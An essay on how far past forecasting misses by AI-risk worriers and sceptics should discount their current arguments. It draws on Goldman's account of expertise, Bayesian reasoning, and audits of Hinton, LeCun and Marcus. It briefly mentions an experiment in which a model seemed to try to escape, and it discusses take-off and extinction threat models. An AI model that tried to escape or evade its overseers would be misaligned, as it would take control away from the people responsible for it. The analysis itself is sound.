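# How Much Past Forecasting Misses Should Discount Current Arguments About AI Risk

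## What a past miss can count against

People have been forecasting the effects of artificial intelligence for decades, and many of the forecasts have failed. Some came from people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and some from people who dismiss the warning, and each camp now cites the other's failures as a reason not to listen. Judging whether that is a good reason is part of an older philosophical problem about how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Here, a *miss* is a forecast that assigned a high probability to something that did not happen, or a low one to something that did. A *track record* is a forecaster's past forecasts together with what happened.

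In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduced in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Five days later, the science writer Philip Ball replied in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). He argued that a job in the industry makes a commentator less trustworthy, and the line under the headline read "most of their predictions have been wrong". The political scientist John Mueller cited older predictions by people outside AI. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalled the British prime minister who thought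 the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war.

Sceptics' past misses are also held against them. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) collected remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that AI would get much better, compared them with what later models did, and called Pinker stubborn.

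People who say "they were wrong before" might be trying to lower trust in a probability someone has stated, trust in an argument someone has given, or the probability of the conclusion itself. They seldom say which they mean, and it makes a large difference.

Past misses can count against a person's stated probability while leaving much of the worry about AI in place. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, reviewed old forecasts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to develop that worry and who by 2022 put the chance of human extinction near 100%. Garfinkel concluded that readers should not give that number special weight. But he also recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he called "extremely high".

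A miss counts against an argument when the failed forecast followed from a premise that the argument still uses. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a claim of this sort in August 2025 when he wrote "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (Fortune, 2025). The premise was a rapid take-off, in which one leading model improves itself and leaves all others behind. In the longer text, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he pointed out that the leading models were clustering around similar scores and overtaking one another. If that is evidence against rapid take-off, it weakens every argument that depends on rapid take-off, but no others. Mueller's examples count for less. Morgenthau's forecast, for instance, rested on the instability of the international system, which is not a premise of any standard argument about AI. At most, Mueller's list shows that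 confident prophecies of doom are common and usually false, which is a reason to give a new one a low probability before hearing the case for it.

Of the three, the conclusion is the hardest for a past miss to count against, because a catastrophe can be on its way even if everyone who predicted it reasoned badly. A miss lowers the probability of catastrophe only by weakening the number or the argument, and only as far as the reader's belief rested on them. If someone thinks extinction is 10% likely purely because Hubinger said so, a bad forecasting record at Anthropic should lower their estimate a lot, but it should have very little effect on someone who reached 10% another way.

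### Deference, and the reader who cannot check

*Deference* means moving your own probability towards someone else's because they hold it, without checking their reasons. Everyone does this with doctors and structural engineers, and for most questions there is no alternative. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard account of how to do it well in *Experts* (2001), where he imagined a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. The novice cannot settle the matter from personal knowledge, because much of what the experts say is *esoteric*, meaning that people without the training cannot tell whether it is true. So the novice needs evidence about the experts, and Goldman listed five sources: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

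Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Goldman would ask how independent those opinions are. A guru's blind followers believe whatever the guru believes, true or false, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own testimony, however many of them there are. The researchers in the survey are surely not blind followers, but many of them have read the same few books, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of 1,580 people who had formed their opinions independently.

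A source's interests can matter a great deal. Goldman reports a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Some commentators similarly suspect AI companies of talking up the danger to sell their products or to bring about regulation that shuts out rivals. Alexander answers that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

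Goldman thought that an expert's track record "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". Novices can use it because some claims that only specialists can judge when they are made can later be checked by anyone. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. If someone repeatedly makes such claims before novices can check them, and the claims repeatedly come true, a novice can infer that the person has expertise without sharing it. The inference is strongest when there were very many possible answers, as with the series of steps that lands a spacecraft on the moon, because a lucky guess can't then explain the success.

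Goldman admitted that novices can only occasionally get hold of such records. With AI, readers also can't check the forecast they care about most, whether it will cause human extinction, in time for the result to be useful. They can check how the same people did on other questions, but those questions may require different knowledge. Marcus makes a similar complaint about AI companies' staff, arguing that their technical skill is no sign that they understand how the rest of the world works, including how wars work. *Evaluating expertise* distinguishes "black box" judgements of an expert, which are based only on past accuracy, from "clear box" judgements, which are based on how the expert reaches conclusions. Clear box judgements help when the record is thin and when readers want to know how far the expertise extends.

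### When the argument replaces the arguer

During his quarrel with Alexander, Pinker insisted that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person" (Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*). A track record complicates this distinction because it is a fact about a person that people use against an idea. There is a fairly exact account of when this is justified.

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener might reasonably give the geologist a 90% chance of being right and the teenager 10%. But if both then present full and equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and the listener is competent to follow them, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears.

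The probability theory behind this is easiest to see with a garden sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Then knowing only that it is night, one should think the pavement 9% likely to be slippery. Knowing that the sprinkler is on, one should say 90%. Knowing both, one should still say 90%. Night mattered only because of what it suggested about the sprinkler, and once the sprinkler is known, night is irrelevant. Statisticians say that the sprinkler *screens off* the night. Yudkowsky gives experts the same structure. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to produce belief in experts, so that

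P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument).

Past misses are evidence about how well an expert's beliefs follow the good arguments. A reader who has the whole argument in hand no longer needs to know that. By the same reasoning a brilliant record adds nothing either, which admirers of successful forecasters tend to forget. (Yudkowsky's own record is much disputed, so the rule is a convenient one for its author. Yudkowsky sets out only half of the derivation, too, and refers readers to Judea Pearl's textbooks on probability and causation, where they can check the rest without trusting Yudkowsky.)

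A reader may not have "the whole argument". Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can get rid of authority completely, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and the strength of a step may depend on intuitions that took thirty years to acquire. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting under the essay, added that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. In that case, a reader who checks every published line still hasn't checked most of the reasons behind the conclusion.

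So the arguer's record still matters, roughly in proportion to how much of the argument the reader hasn't checked. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has several steps. A reader has checked all but one and thinks it 80% likely that those hold. She can't judge the last step, say a claim about what training can and cannot remove from an AI system, so she relies on the arguer's word. If the arguer's record is good, she might give that step 90%, which puts the whole argument at 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If the record is bad, she might give it 50%, which puts the whole argument at 40%. If she later learns enough to judge the step herself, her own judgement replaces the record.

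However, readers are poor judges of how much of an argument they have checked. Another commenter on the essay had listened to a lot of popular cranks and noticed that their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments. A single flaw can invalidate an argument, and a partial check may well miss it. A reader who feels after an evening's reading that the case for AI catastrophe is airtight, or that it is obviously silly, should probably assume they have checked less than they think.

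### Bayes' rule and calibration

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Goldman treats an expert's opinion as evidence in this way, comparing how likely the expert would be to believe the claim if it were true with how likely they would be to believe it if it were false.

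Suppose a reader gives some AI catastrophe a 10% chance, then learns that an expert expects it. The reader assumes that such an expert would expect the catastrophe 60% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it were not. That likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability to 25%. The reader then discovers a string of false alarms in the expert's past and decides that the 20% should have been 40%. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to about 14%. In the worst case, the expert would have raised the alarm 60% of the time either way, so the ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 10%.

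A bad forecasting record can remove the support that an expert's opinion gave to a conclusion. If the conclusion had a 10% probability before the expert spoke, disregarding the opinion returns it to 10%, not to zero. To push the probability below 10%, the record would have to show that the expert is more inclined to believe such things when they are false than when they are true, which is a much stronger claim than that the expert is often wrong.

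Most AI forecasters give probabilities, which can be tested for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Ball objects that Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air". Perhaps it was, but a number with no derivation can still come from someone whose numbers are usually about right, and checking that takes many forecasts, not one. Mueller recognizes this with some irritation, noting that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists can announce that they were "90 percent right". Survival would not make a 10% forecast a miss. A probability with no date is also hard to score. Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three without saying when.

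A poorly calibrated forecaster can still be useful, because a reader can correct for an error that always runs in the same direction. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued this in reply to Garfinkel. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the key claims behind his research, and Ngo gives them 10%. Ngo would halve the 90% for overconfidence, then give the resulting 45% a weight of 30% and his own figure the remaining 70%. The result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%, double his starting figure. His larger point was that original thinkers are valuable for the ideas they bring to attention, and that a mixed record comes with making big claims. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but denied that this is a reason to give his probabilities extra weight. Someone deciding where to spend money needs probabilities as well as ideas. Another participant calculated that if AI is 99.99%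 certain to kill everyone, work on preventing extinction by pandemic loses 99.99% of its value, but if the probability is under 50%, it loses less than half.

### Arguments and trends

How a miss affects an argument also depends on the kind of forecast. An *argument-driven forecast* derives its conclusion from premises about how something works, with little or no past data on the outcome itself. One example is the sudden take-off that Yudkowsky defended in a 2008 debate with Hanson, in which a small team with modest computing power finds a few deep insights and writes an AI that reprograms itself to vastly greater ability. There were no earlier take-offs to extrapolate from. The support, as Garfinkel summarises it, came from considerations such as the small size of the human genome (under a gigabyte) and the large gap in accomplishment between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky put down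 to a small difference in brain architecture.

An *extrapolation-driven forecast* extends a measured trend. For example, Alexander argues against Pinker that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. This forecast doesn't require a theory of what intelligence is, but it does require the trend to continue for long enough. Many warnings use a trend to predict very capable AI and an argument to predict that it will be dangerous, and a miss on one part may be only weak evidence about the other.

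A reader who wants to use a track record has to collect it fairly, measure how much evidence each miss provides, and separate real predictions from explanations fitted to events afterwards. The reader can then ask whether a forecast rested on an argument or a trend, and whether accuracy about the near term carries over to long-run risk. The last step is to put a number on the discount.

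## Collecting the record fairly

Anyone who has written about technology for twenty years has been wrong about something, so a critic can compile a damning list of failed predictions for almost anybody. Garfinkel at least admitted to choosing Yudkowsky's forecasts selectively. Many people who compile such lists don't admit this, and their readers can't tell how many successful predictions the list leaves out.

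The best protection against a biased record is to write down a search rule before looking, specifying whose statements to read, from which years and places, and what counts as a forecast. The record then includes every forecast that fits the rule, right or wrong, with its date and original wording. It also lists people who fit the rule but never made a checkable claim, with the forecast left blank, because readers will otherwise mistake their lack of misses for accuracy.

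A few people keep records like this of their own forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each issue with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following issue. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half. A critic could accurately quote only the 23 failures and still badly mislead readers about the record, because the other 46 came true at least in part.

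It also helps to collect forecasts before anyone knows how they turned out, as *2025 in AI predictions* does with entries from many sides. For example, the researcher Davidad guessed that by December 2026 the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms would "probably be closed". The compiler could not have picked that entry for being wrong. When an audit has to look backwards, the auditor can at least disclose their opinions. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu Told readers about two earlier pieces before checking the AI critic's predictions. One found futurists' predictions generally wrong, and the other warned against underestimating AI's effect on jobs.

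### Coffee, halibut and Rutherford

In 2024, Alexander complained on the blog Astral Codex Ten about people who kept arguing that nothing terrible will happen with AI because people once worried about something else (overpopulation, global cooling, in one case coffee) and nothing terrible happened. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

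His serious objection was about sampling. Suppose someone arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine mentions that Russia has very good tanks. If you know they went looking for points in Russia's favour, you learn almost nothing, because any large army is better than its opponent at something. You would learn a little if they had picked one aspect of the war at random and found Russia ahead.

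How much a false alarm should count as evidence depends on how it was chosen. Suppose that either 95% of alarms about new technology are false or only 50% are. Someone who searches a hundred past alarms for a false one is practically certain to find it in either case, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the result shouldn't change anyone's mind. If they pick one alarm at random and it turns out to be false, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 in favor of the 95% hypothesis. If they pick ten at random and all ten are false, the ratio is 1.9^10, or about 600, which would be very strong evidence. Someone presumably chose the coffee story because the alarm was false.

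Alexander then noticed that his own side did the same thing. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who warns about the technology, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander had enjoyed the story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it is a single example, and Russell chose it because the expert was wrong. Plenty of people have correctly said that perpetual motion machines are impossible. The Rutherford story refutes anyone who is 100% certain that experts never make this mistake, but hardly anyone is that certain.

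### Are alarms about technology usually wrong?

The coffee argument is bad, but its conclusion could well be true. Readers who replied on Astral Codex Ten offered better arguments. One suggested that most threats don't materialise when the people promoting them stand to gain from being believed, and cited a travelling lightning-rod salesman in a story by Melville. Another had a friend who distrusts experts specifically when they make long-term predictions of catastrophe. The best version is probably that alarms about new technology have usually been wrong, so any new one should start with a low probability and need a lot of evidence to raise it.

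To establish that, Alexander wrote, someone would have to show that panics are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. He placed this somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle". It would be a lot of work, but a researcher could fix a list of technologies in advance, read what newspapers and professional journals printed about each in its first ten years, record every warning, and have someone else grade the outcomes.

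The list would have to include technologies that nobody warned about. Suppose people warned about 100 technologies, 10 of which did serious harm, and gave no warning about another 900, 9 of which did serious harm. The warnings would be wrong 90% of the time, but 10% of the technologies people warned about would have done serious harm, compared with 1% of the others. Warnings can therefore be useful evidence even if most are wrong, though people who say that warnings are usually wrong tend to assume otherwise.

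It is also hard to decide which alarms are similar enough to count. At a conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world. One writer who worries about AI risk looked for those fears and found nobody who had expected either technology to do so. Victorian doctors did warn in medical journals that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that lighting companies bury their overhead wires after a lineman died on them in public view. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider would end the world, and one of them sued to stop it in 2008. But physicists were confident that the collider was safe, whereas many of the people worried about AI are experts.

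A rule that admits railway madness therefore collects alarms of a rather different sort, but admitting only leading experts' warnings of extinction leaves very few cases, perhaps little more than the Manhattan Project scientists' fears about nuclear weapons. Any list of past extinction alarms must also consist entirely of false ones, because nobody would be left to compile a list after a true one, so the perfect record of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems.

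Even when people agree on which forecasts to count, they can grade them wrongly. The standard example is Y2K. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900, and people feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail. Programmers spent more than a decade on repairs, governments spent billions, and the United States and Russia worked together to stop a glitch in either country's early-warning system from setting off a nuclear launch. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and many people now remember the episode as a humiliation for the experts.

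But the experts mainly warned that systems would fail unless somebody fixed them. People did fix them, so the uneventful new year was not a miss. Other people insisted in late 1999 that the repairs had not worked and could not work, and they were wrong. A fair record lists the two claims separately. The conditional warning was not a clear hit either, because nobody can find out what would have happened if half as much had been spent on repairs. One of Alexander's readers had expected real damage from the roughly half of small businesses that did nothing to prepare, and is still puzzled that they suffered so little. Another suggested that they were using off-the-shelf software that its makers had already repaired. Warnings about AI will be just as hard to grade if companies and governments act on them.

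Some alarms that people remember as false were partly true. The pseudonymous blogger algon33 argued in October 2025, in *The Doomers Were Right*, that this is the case for many of the stock examples. Coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution, as rulers had feared. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books made educated people less able to recite long poems from memory. In algon33's view, those who raised these alarms were right about the effects but often wrong about the overall result, because they missed the benefits.

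We should therefore record whether the predicted effect occurred and, separately, whether it was as bad as predicted. The second judgment depends on whose values we use. Someone who grew up with books does not miss the recitation, though someone from Homer's time might think us greatly impoverished. Like the coffee story, algon33's examples were not chosen at random, and algon33 gives no data for some of them, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

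### Looking for false alarms about AI

In early 2025, the writer who investigated trains and electricity also looked for false alarms about AI. Critics often accuse safety advocates of crying wolf, but the writer examined articles and posts making this accusation and found that none cited an actual failed prediction. So the writer asked on Twitter for examples, accepting only specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that events had since proved false.

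No reply met this standard. The closest was about StopAI, a protest group. Someone said the group used to claim on its website that every model trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations risked a sudden take-off and human extinction, and that it demanded companies delete all such models. The writer couldn't verify this but wasn't surprised by it, and called it the most straightforward case of crying wolf. Others brought up GPT-2, which OpenAI at first held back as too dangerous to release, but OpenAI's stated worries were about misinformation and similar misuse, not catastrophe.

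This is weak evidence that there were few false alarms. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer admitted that their followers came disproportionately from their own side of the debate. Most critics of AI safety, who have the most reason to remember such predictions, never saw it. After the writer published the results, a researcher pointed to a popular account's post about an experiment in which a model seemed to try to escape. The researcher considered the post a misleading alarm, but another reader thought it was a fair summary. The search was also narrow. A search for failed forecasts of any kind by prominent people worried about AI would have found Garfinkel's list and Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

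Several replies offered calls for regulation as if they were forecasts. Neither the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training large models nor Yudkowsky's article in *Time* that year contained a dated prediction of disaster. People can support a precaution without predicting a disaster. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above C / L. A rule that costs a billion dollars and would prevent a trillion dollars of damage is worth having at any probability above 0.1%, so several years without a disaster would not show that its supporters were wrong.

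Still, a call for precaution is some evidence of how likely its proponents think the harm is. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict controls on models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations, on the grounds that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could already download, was above the lower limit. The writer considered the low limit a mistake but not a failed prediction, which seems right. The record should list proposals like this separately and give them less weight than dated forecasts.

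Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when dangerous AI will arrive. The record should therefore list no forecast from him on that question, and neither critics nor admirers can cite one. The writer did set a deadline, saying that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that the safety community cried wolf.

### Hinton and the radiologists

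Geoffrey Hinton helped invent modern deep learning and is now one of the best-known people warning about it. His most famous miss is a 2016 forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. As The New Republic quotes him, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of wrong predictions, omits the added sentence and gives the predicted date as 2021. The ten years ran out in November 2026, as a commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* had calculated in advance.

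People also disagree about what Hinton predicted. According to *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, he had said that AI would do everything radiologists can do. In May 2025, Hinton said that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His original wording could refer only to image analysis, but he also said that people should stop training radiologists, which makes little sense unless he expected the jobs to go. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and not yet looked down.

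His memory of the occasion may be no better than his critics'. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said that he hadn't thought of it as a public statement because it was "just a lecture at a hospital". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers him on stage with two other famous AI researchers, neither of whom objected. Data Skeptic gives the event as the 2016 Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference. (He may have been thinking of another talk.)

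Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over the reading of scans, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was clearly bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that there is a shortage. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Some of the other evidence people cite against Hinton is less relevant. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts the forecast with a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the results.

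The prediction about reading scans is harder to grade. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress, reports that a model released in 2017 detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and that US regulators have cleared over 700 radiology models. So Hinton was right about some tasks under test conditions, well within his five years. But most of those models look for one condition in one type of image, and their performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital.

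Newer general-purpose models accept almost any image. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven of the leading models on 32 real cases and found that they stop analyzing an image after detecting one abnormality. However, each case contained a feature known to defeat pattern-matching, so the test doesn't measure how the models compare with radiologists on routine scans. The fairest grade for the prediction is probably a miss at five years and a partial success at ten.

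In the 2026 interview, Hinton said he was wrong about jobs because cheaper readings led doctors to order more scans, and because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images, although one of Mousa's readers objected that the study counted meals as working time and included specialists who perform procedures. Rules also matter, since Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, pays for a reading only if a licensed doctor does the final reading.

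Collecting everyone's 2016 forecasts about radiology would have turned up some successes. In November of that year Keith Dreyer, a radiologist in Boston, told a radiologists' conference that AI would strengthen the profession rather than make it obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). He was right, although he was also telling radiologists what they wanted to hear. Gans and his co-authors listed five jobs in medical imaging that would still need humans, at least in the short and medium term, and Gans admits that he checked their old book before claiming credit. Some of Hinton's forecasts are also still open. In 2023 he predicted that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so that forecast can't be called a miss before 2043.

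### LeCun and Marcus

Sceptics need the same treatment, and so do the tournament forecasters who underestimated AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. He has also said many times that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In January 2025 he said there was "absolutely no way" that autoregressive language models of "the type that we know today" would reach it, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. (An autoregressive model writes one small piece of text at a time, each based on what came before.) He has also said that training on text alone would never be enough, as quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*.

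Both entries should stay open. Neither claim has a date, so events can prove them wrong but never right. They are also easy to defend, because companies now train their leading models on images as well as text and add other kinds of training afterwards. If one of those models reached human level, LeCun could say it was no longer the type he meant. In April 2026 he was still arguing that AI needs a new approach, in which systems learn to predict the consequences of actions in the world (Brown University, 2026).

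Some of his other statements were claims about AI at the time, not forecasts. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*, recorded before ChatGPT existed, he said that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, and that nobody knew how to represent the many ways a video might continue. In the same conversation he called learning to fill in missing pieces of text or video "our best shot at the moment", and said it wasn't clear whether this would lead to human-level intelligence or only to the level of a cat. Language models learn this way, so a fair record would count the remark in his favour, though his critics seldom mention it.

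LeCun's argument that autoregressive models are "doomed" had testable consequences. If each piece of text has a probability e of introducing an error, and the model can't recover, an answer n pieces long stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.1% and n is 5,000, that is under 1%. A reply, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, pointed out that a model which had seen enough mistakes being corrected would learn to correct its own. LeCun was wrong on this point, since later models do check their work over long stretches of reasoning and get better answers by doing so. He was also wrong to say, in an interview summarised by Big Technology Podcast, that language models could not make scientific discoveries, since systems built on them have now proved open mathematical conjectures. He could still defend his narrower claim that they can't come up with the questions.

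Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, has made far more claims that people can check. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would not do at least three of five things before 2029, one of which was to read a novel and answer complicated questions about it, according to Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*. Forecasts should be this specific, and this one has two years left to run. Marcus has also been right against Musk, who predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, which did not happen. In Fortune (2025), Marcus traced that forecast to the idea that more computing power is enough to produce superintelligence, which he rejected.

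In much of his other work, Marcus finds things that current models get wrong. Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* described a pattern in which a company shows off a new model, and then someone, usually Marcus, shows it failing at trivial tasks and argues that these require true intelligence. Marcus was right that the models failed at these tasks, but he also predicted that such failures would continue until someone found a way to give the models an understanding of the world. Alexander noted in a later Astral Codex Ten post that Marcus agreed each generation solves more problems than the last, so a record of this forecast has to follow particular failures over time.

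They have not all turned out the same way. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Marcus, lists their joint articles in *Writings for a general audience*. In April 2025 they published "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated". Three months later they wrote about what it meant that systems from DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The earlier title may have been accurate in April, but it was a bad guide to the rest of the year. Image generators' trouble with the parts of objects lasted longer. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* has an entry on it from October 2022 and another, written with Marcus, from December 2024.

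The largest audit of Marcus avoids picking examples by covering all 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. davegoldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from them and score each against the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, and did best on specific technical criticisms, but his repeated warnings of a financial crash had not come true. No human verified the results, so the audit is much stronger on selection than on grading. The total also mixes forecasts with descriptions of faults that anyone could see at the time, which are much easier to get right. Measuring how well Marcus predicts would require removing those descriptions and scoring only the forecasts.

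## Measuring how much one miss shows

Counting hits and misses is a poor way to read a record, because a forecaster who said 55% and one who said 99% were not equally wrong. It also matters what other people were saying. Suppose one forecaster gave an event probability p and a rival gave it q. If the event doesn't happen, then by Bayes' rule the odds in the rival's favour rise by a factor of

(1 − q) / (1 − p).

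Suppose a forecaster gave a 90% chance to something that didn't happen. If a rival gave it 10%, the miss favors the rival by a factor of 9. If the rival said 80%, the factor is 2, and if the rival also said 90%, the miss gives no reason to prefer either of them. So a critic who cites a failed forecast still has to find out what others were forecasting at the time.

### Warnings that keep failing

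During the war in Ukraine, some people warned before each delivery of more powerful American weapons that it might provoke Putin into using a nuclear weapon. He didn't, and commentators concluded that the people who worried were wrong. Alexander disagrees in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He compares a theory that each new weapon brings a 2% chance of a nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. A reader who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries pass safely should multiply the odds on the first theory by 0.98 three times, which gives 0.94 to 1. The three failed warnings therefore lower its probability only slightly, from 50% to 48.5%.

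A failed warning discredits a forecaster much more if it was confident. Alexander imagines a pundit, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. Suppose Penny gives this a 90% chance and you would give it 0.00001%, but you trust her judgment as much as your own and so settle on 45%. After three Republican victories and no dictatorship, the odds that Penny is right have been multiplied by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one thousandth, and your estimate should drop from 45% to 0.09%. Against a rival who says zero, one failed warning at 90% lowers the odds that a forecaster is right as much as 114 failed warnings at 2%.

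Alexander's second defence of repeated warnings doesn't need the probabilities to be low. In his example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. Every drug is toxic at some dose, so the doctor was right to keep warning even though the first three doses did no harm.

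The defence works only if the danger rises with each step. Fidel Castro was more likely to die each year than the year before, so a wrong prediction of his death one year did not show that he would survive the next. Penny's elections aren't like this, because a Republican win doesn't make a dictatorship more likely after the next one. When her prediction fails, it makes sense to return to whatever you believed before you listened to her. Alexander admits he got this wrong himself. He had heard false claims in 2020 and 2022 that Joe Biden had dementia, so he dismissed the claim in 2024, although he estimates that a man of that age has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year.

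The patient and the doctor can both be right when safe doses weaken the doctor's theory that the drug is lethal but the next dose is still the most dangerous so far. Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose on offer, and that otherwise the lethal dose is equally likely to be any of ten steps. The first step then has a 9% chance of killing the patient. After three safe steps, the chance that the drug is harmless rises to 14%, and the chance that the fourth step kills rises to 12%. After nine safe steps, the drug is 53% likely to be harmless, and the tenth step is 47% likely to be fatal.

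### Is AI like the drug?

Alexander was answering opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models a little larger than the biggest then in existence. Some of them argued that people had been afraid of smaller models, which turned out to be safe. Alexander replied that it would be surprising if, in the year 2500, AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. He argued that we don't know when it will become able to, so it makes sense to keep checking, even if the first several checks find nothing.

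For hacking this is hard to dispute, but much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether each new model makes extinction more likely. In the drug story only the dose changes, but with AI the protections change too. Aeroplanes have become faster and larger since the 1950s, and flying has become much safer. If safety methods and AI-assisted defences improve faster than the models become dangerous, the tenth model could be less of a threat than the fifth. A sceptic may also agree with LeCun that today's kind of model can't reach human-level intelligence, in which case making it bigger would add little risk of extinction. People who worry can answer that more capable systems are harder for humans to check, so the protections will probably fall behind. That may well be right, but it needs its own argument, because anyone who excuses a failed warning about extinction by saying that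 the danger is rising has assumed something the sceptic denies.

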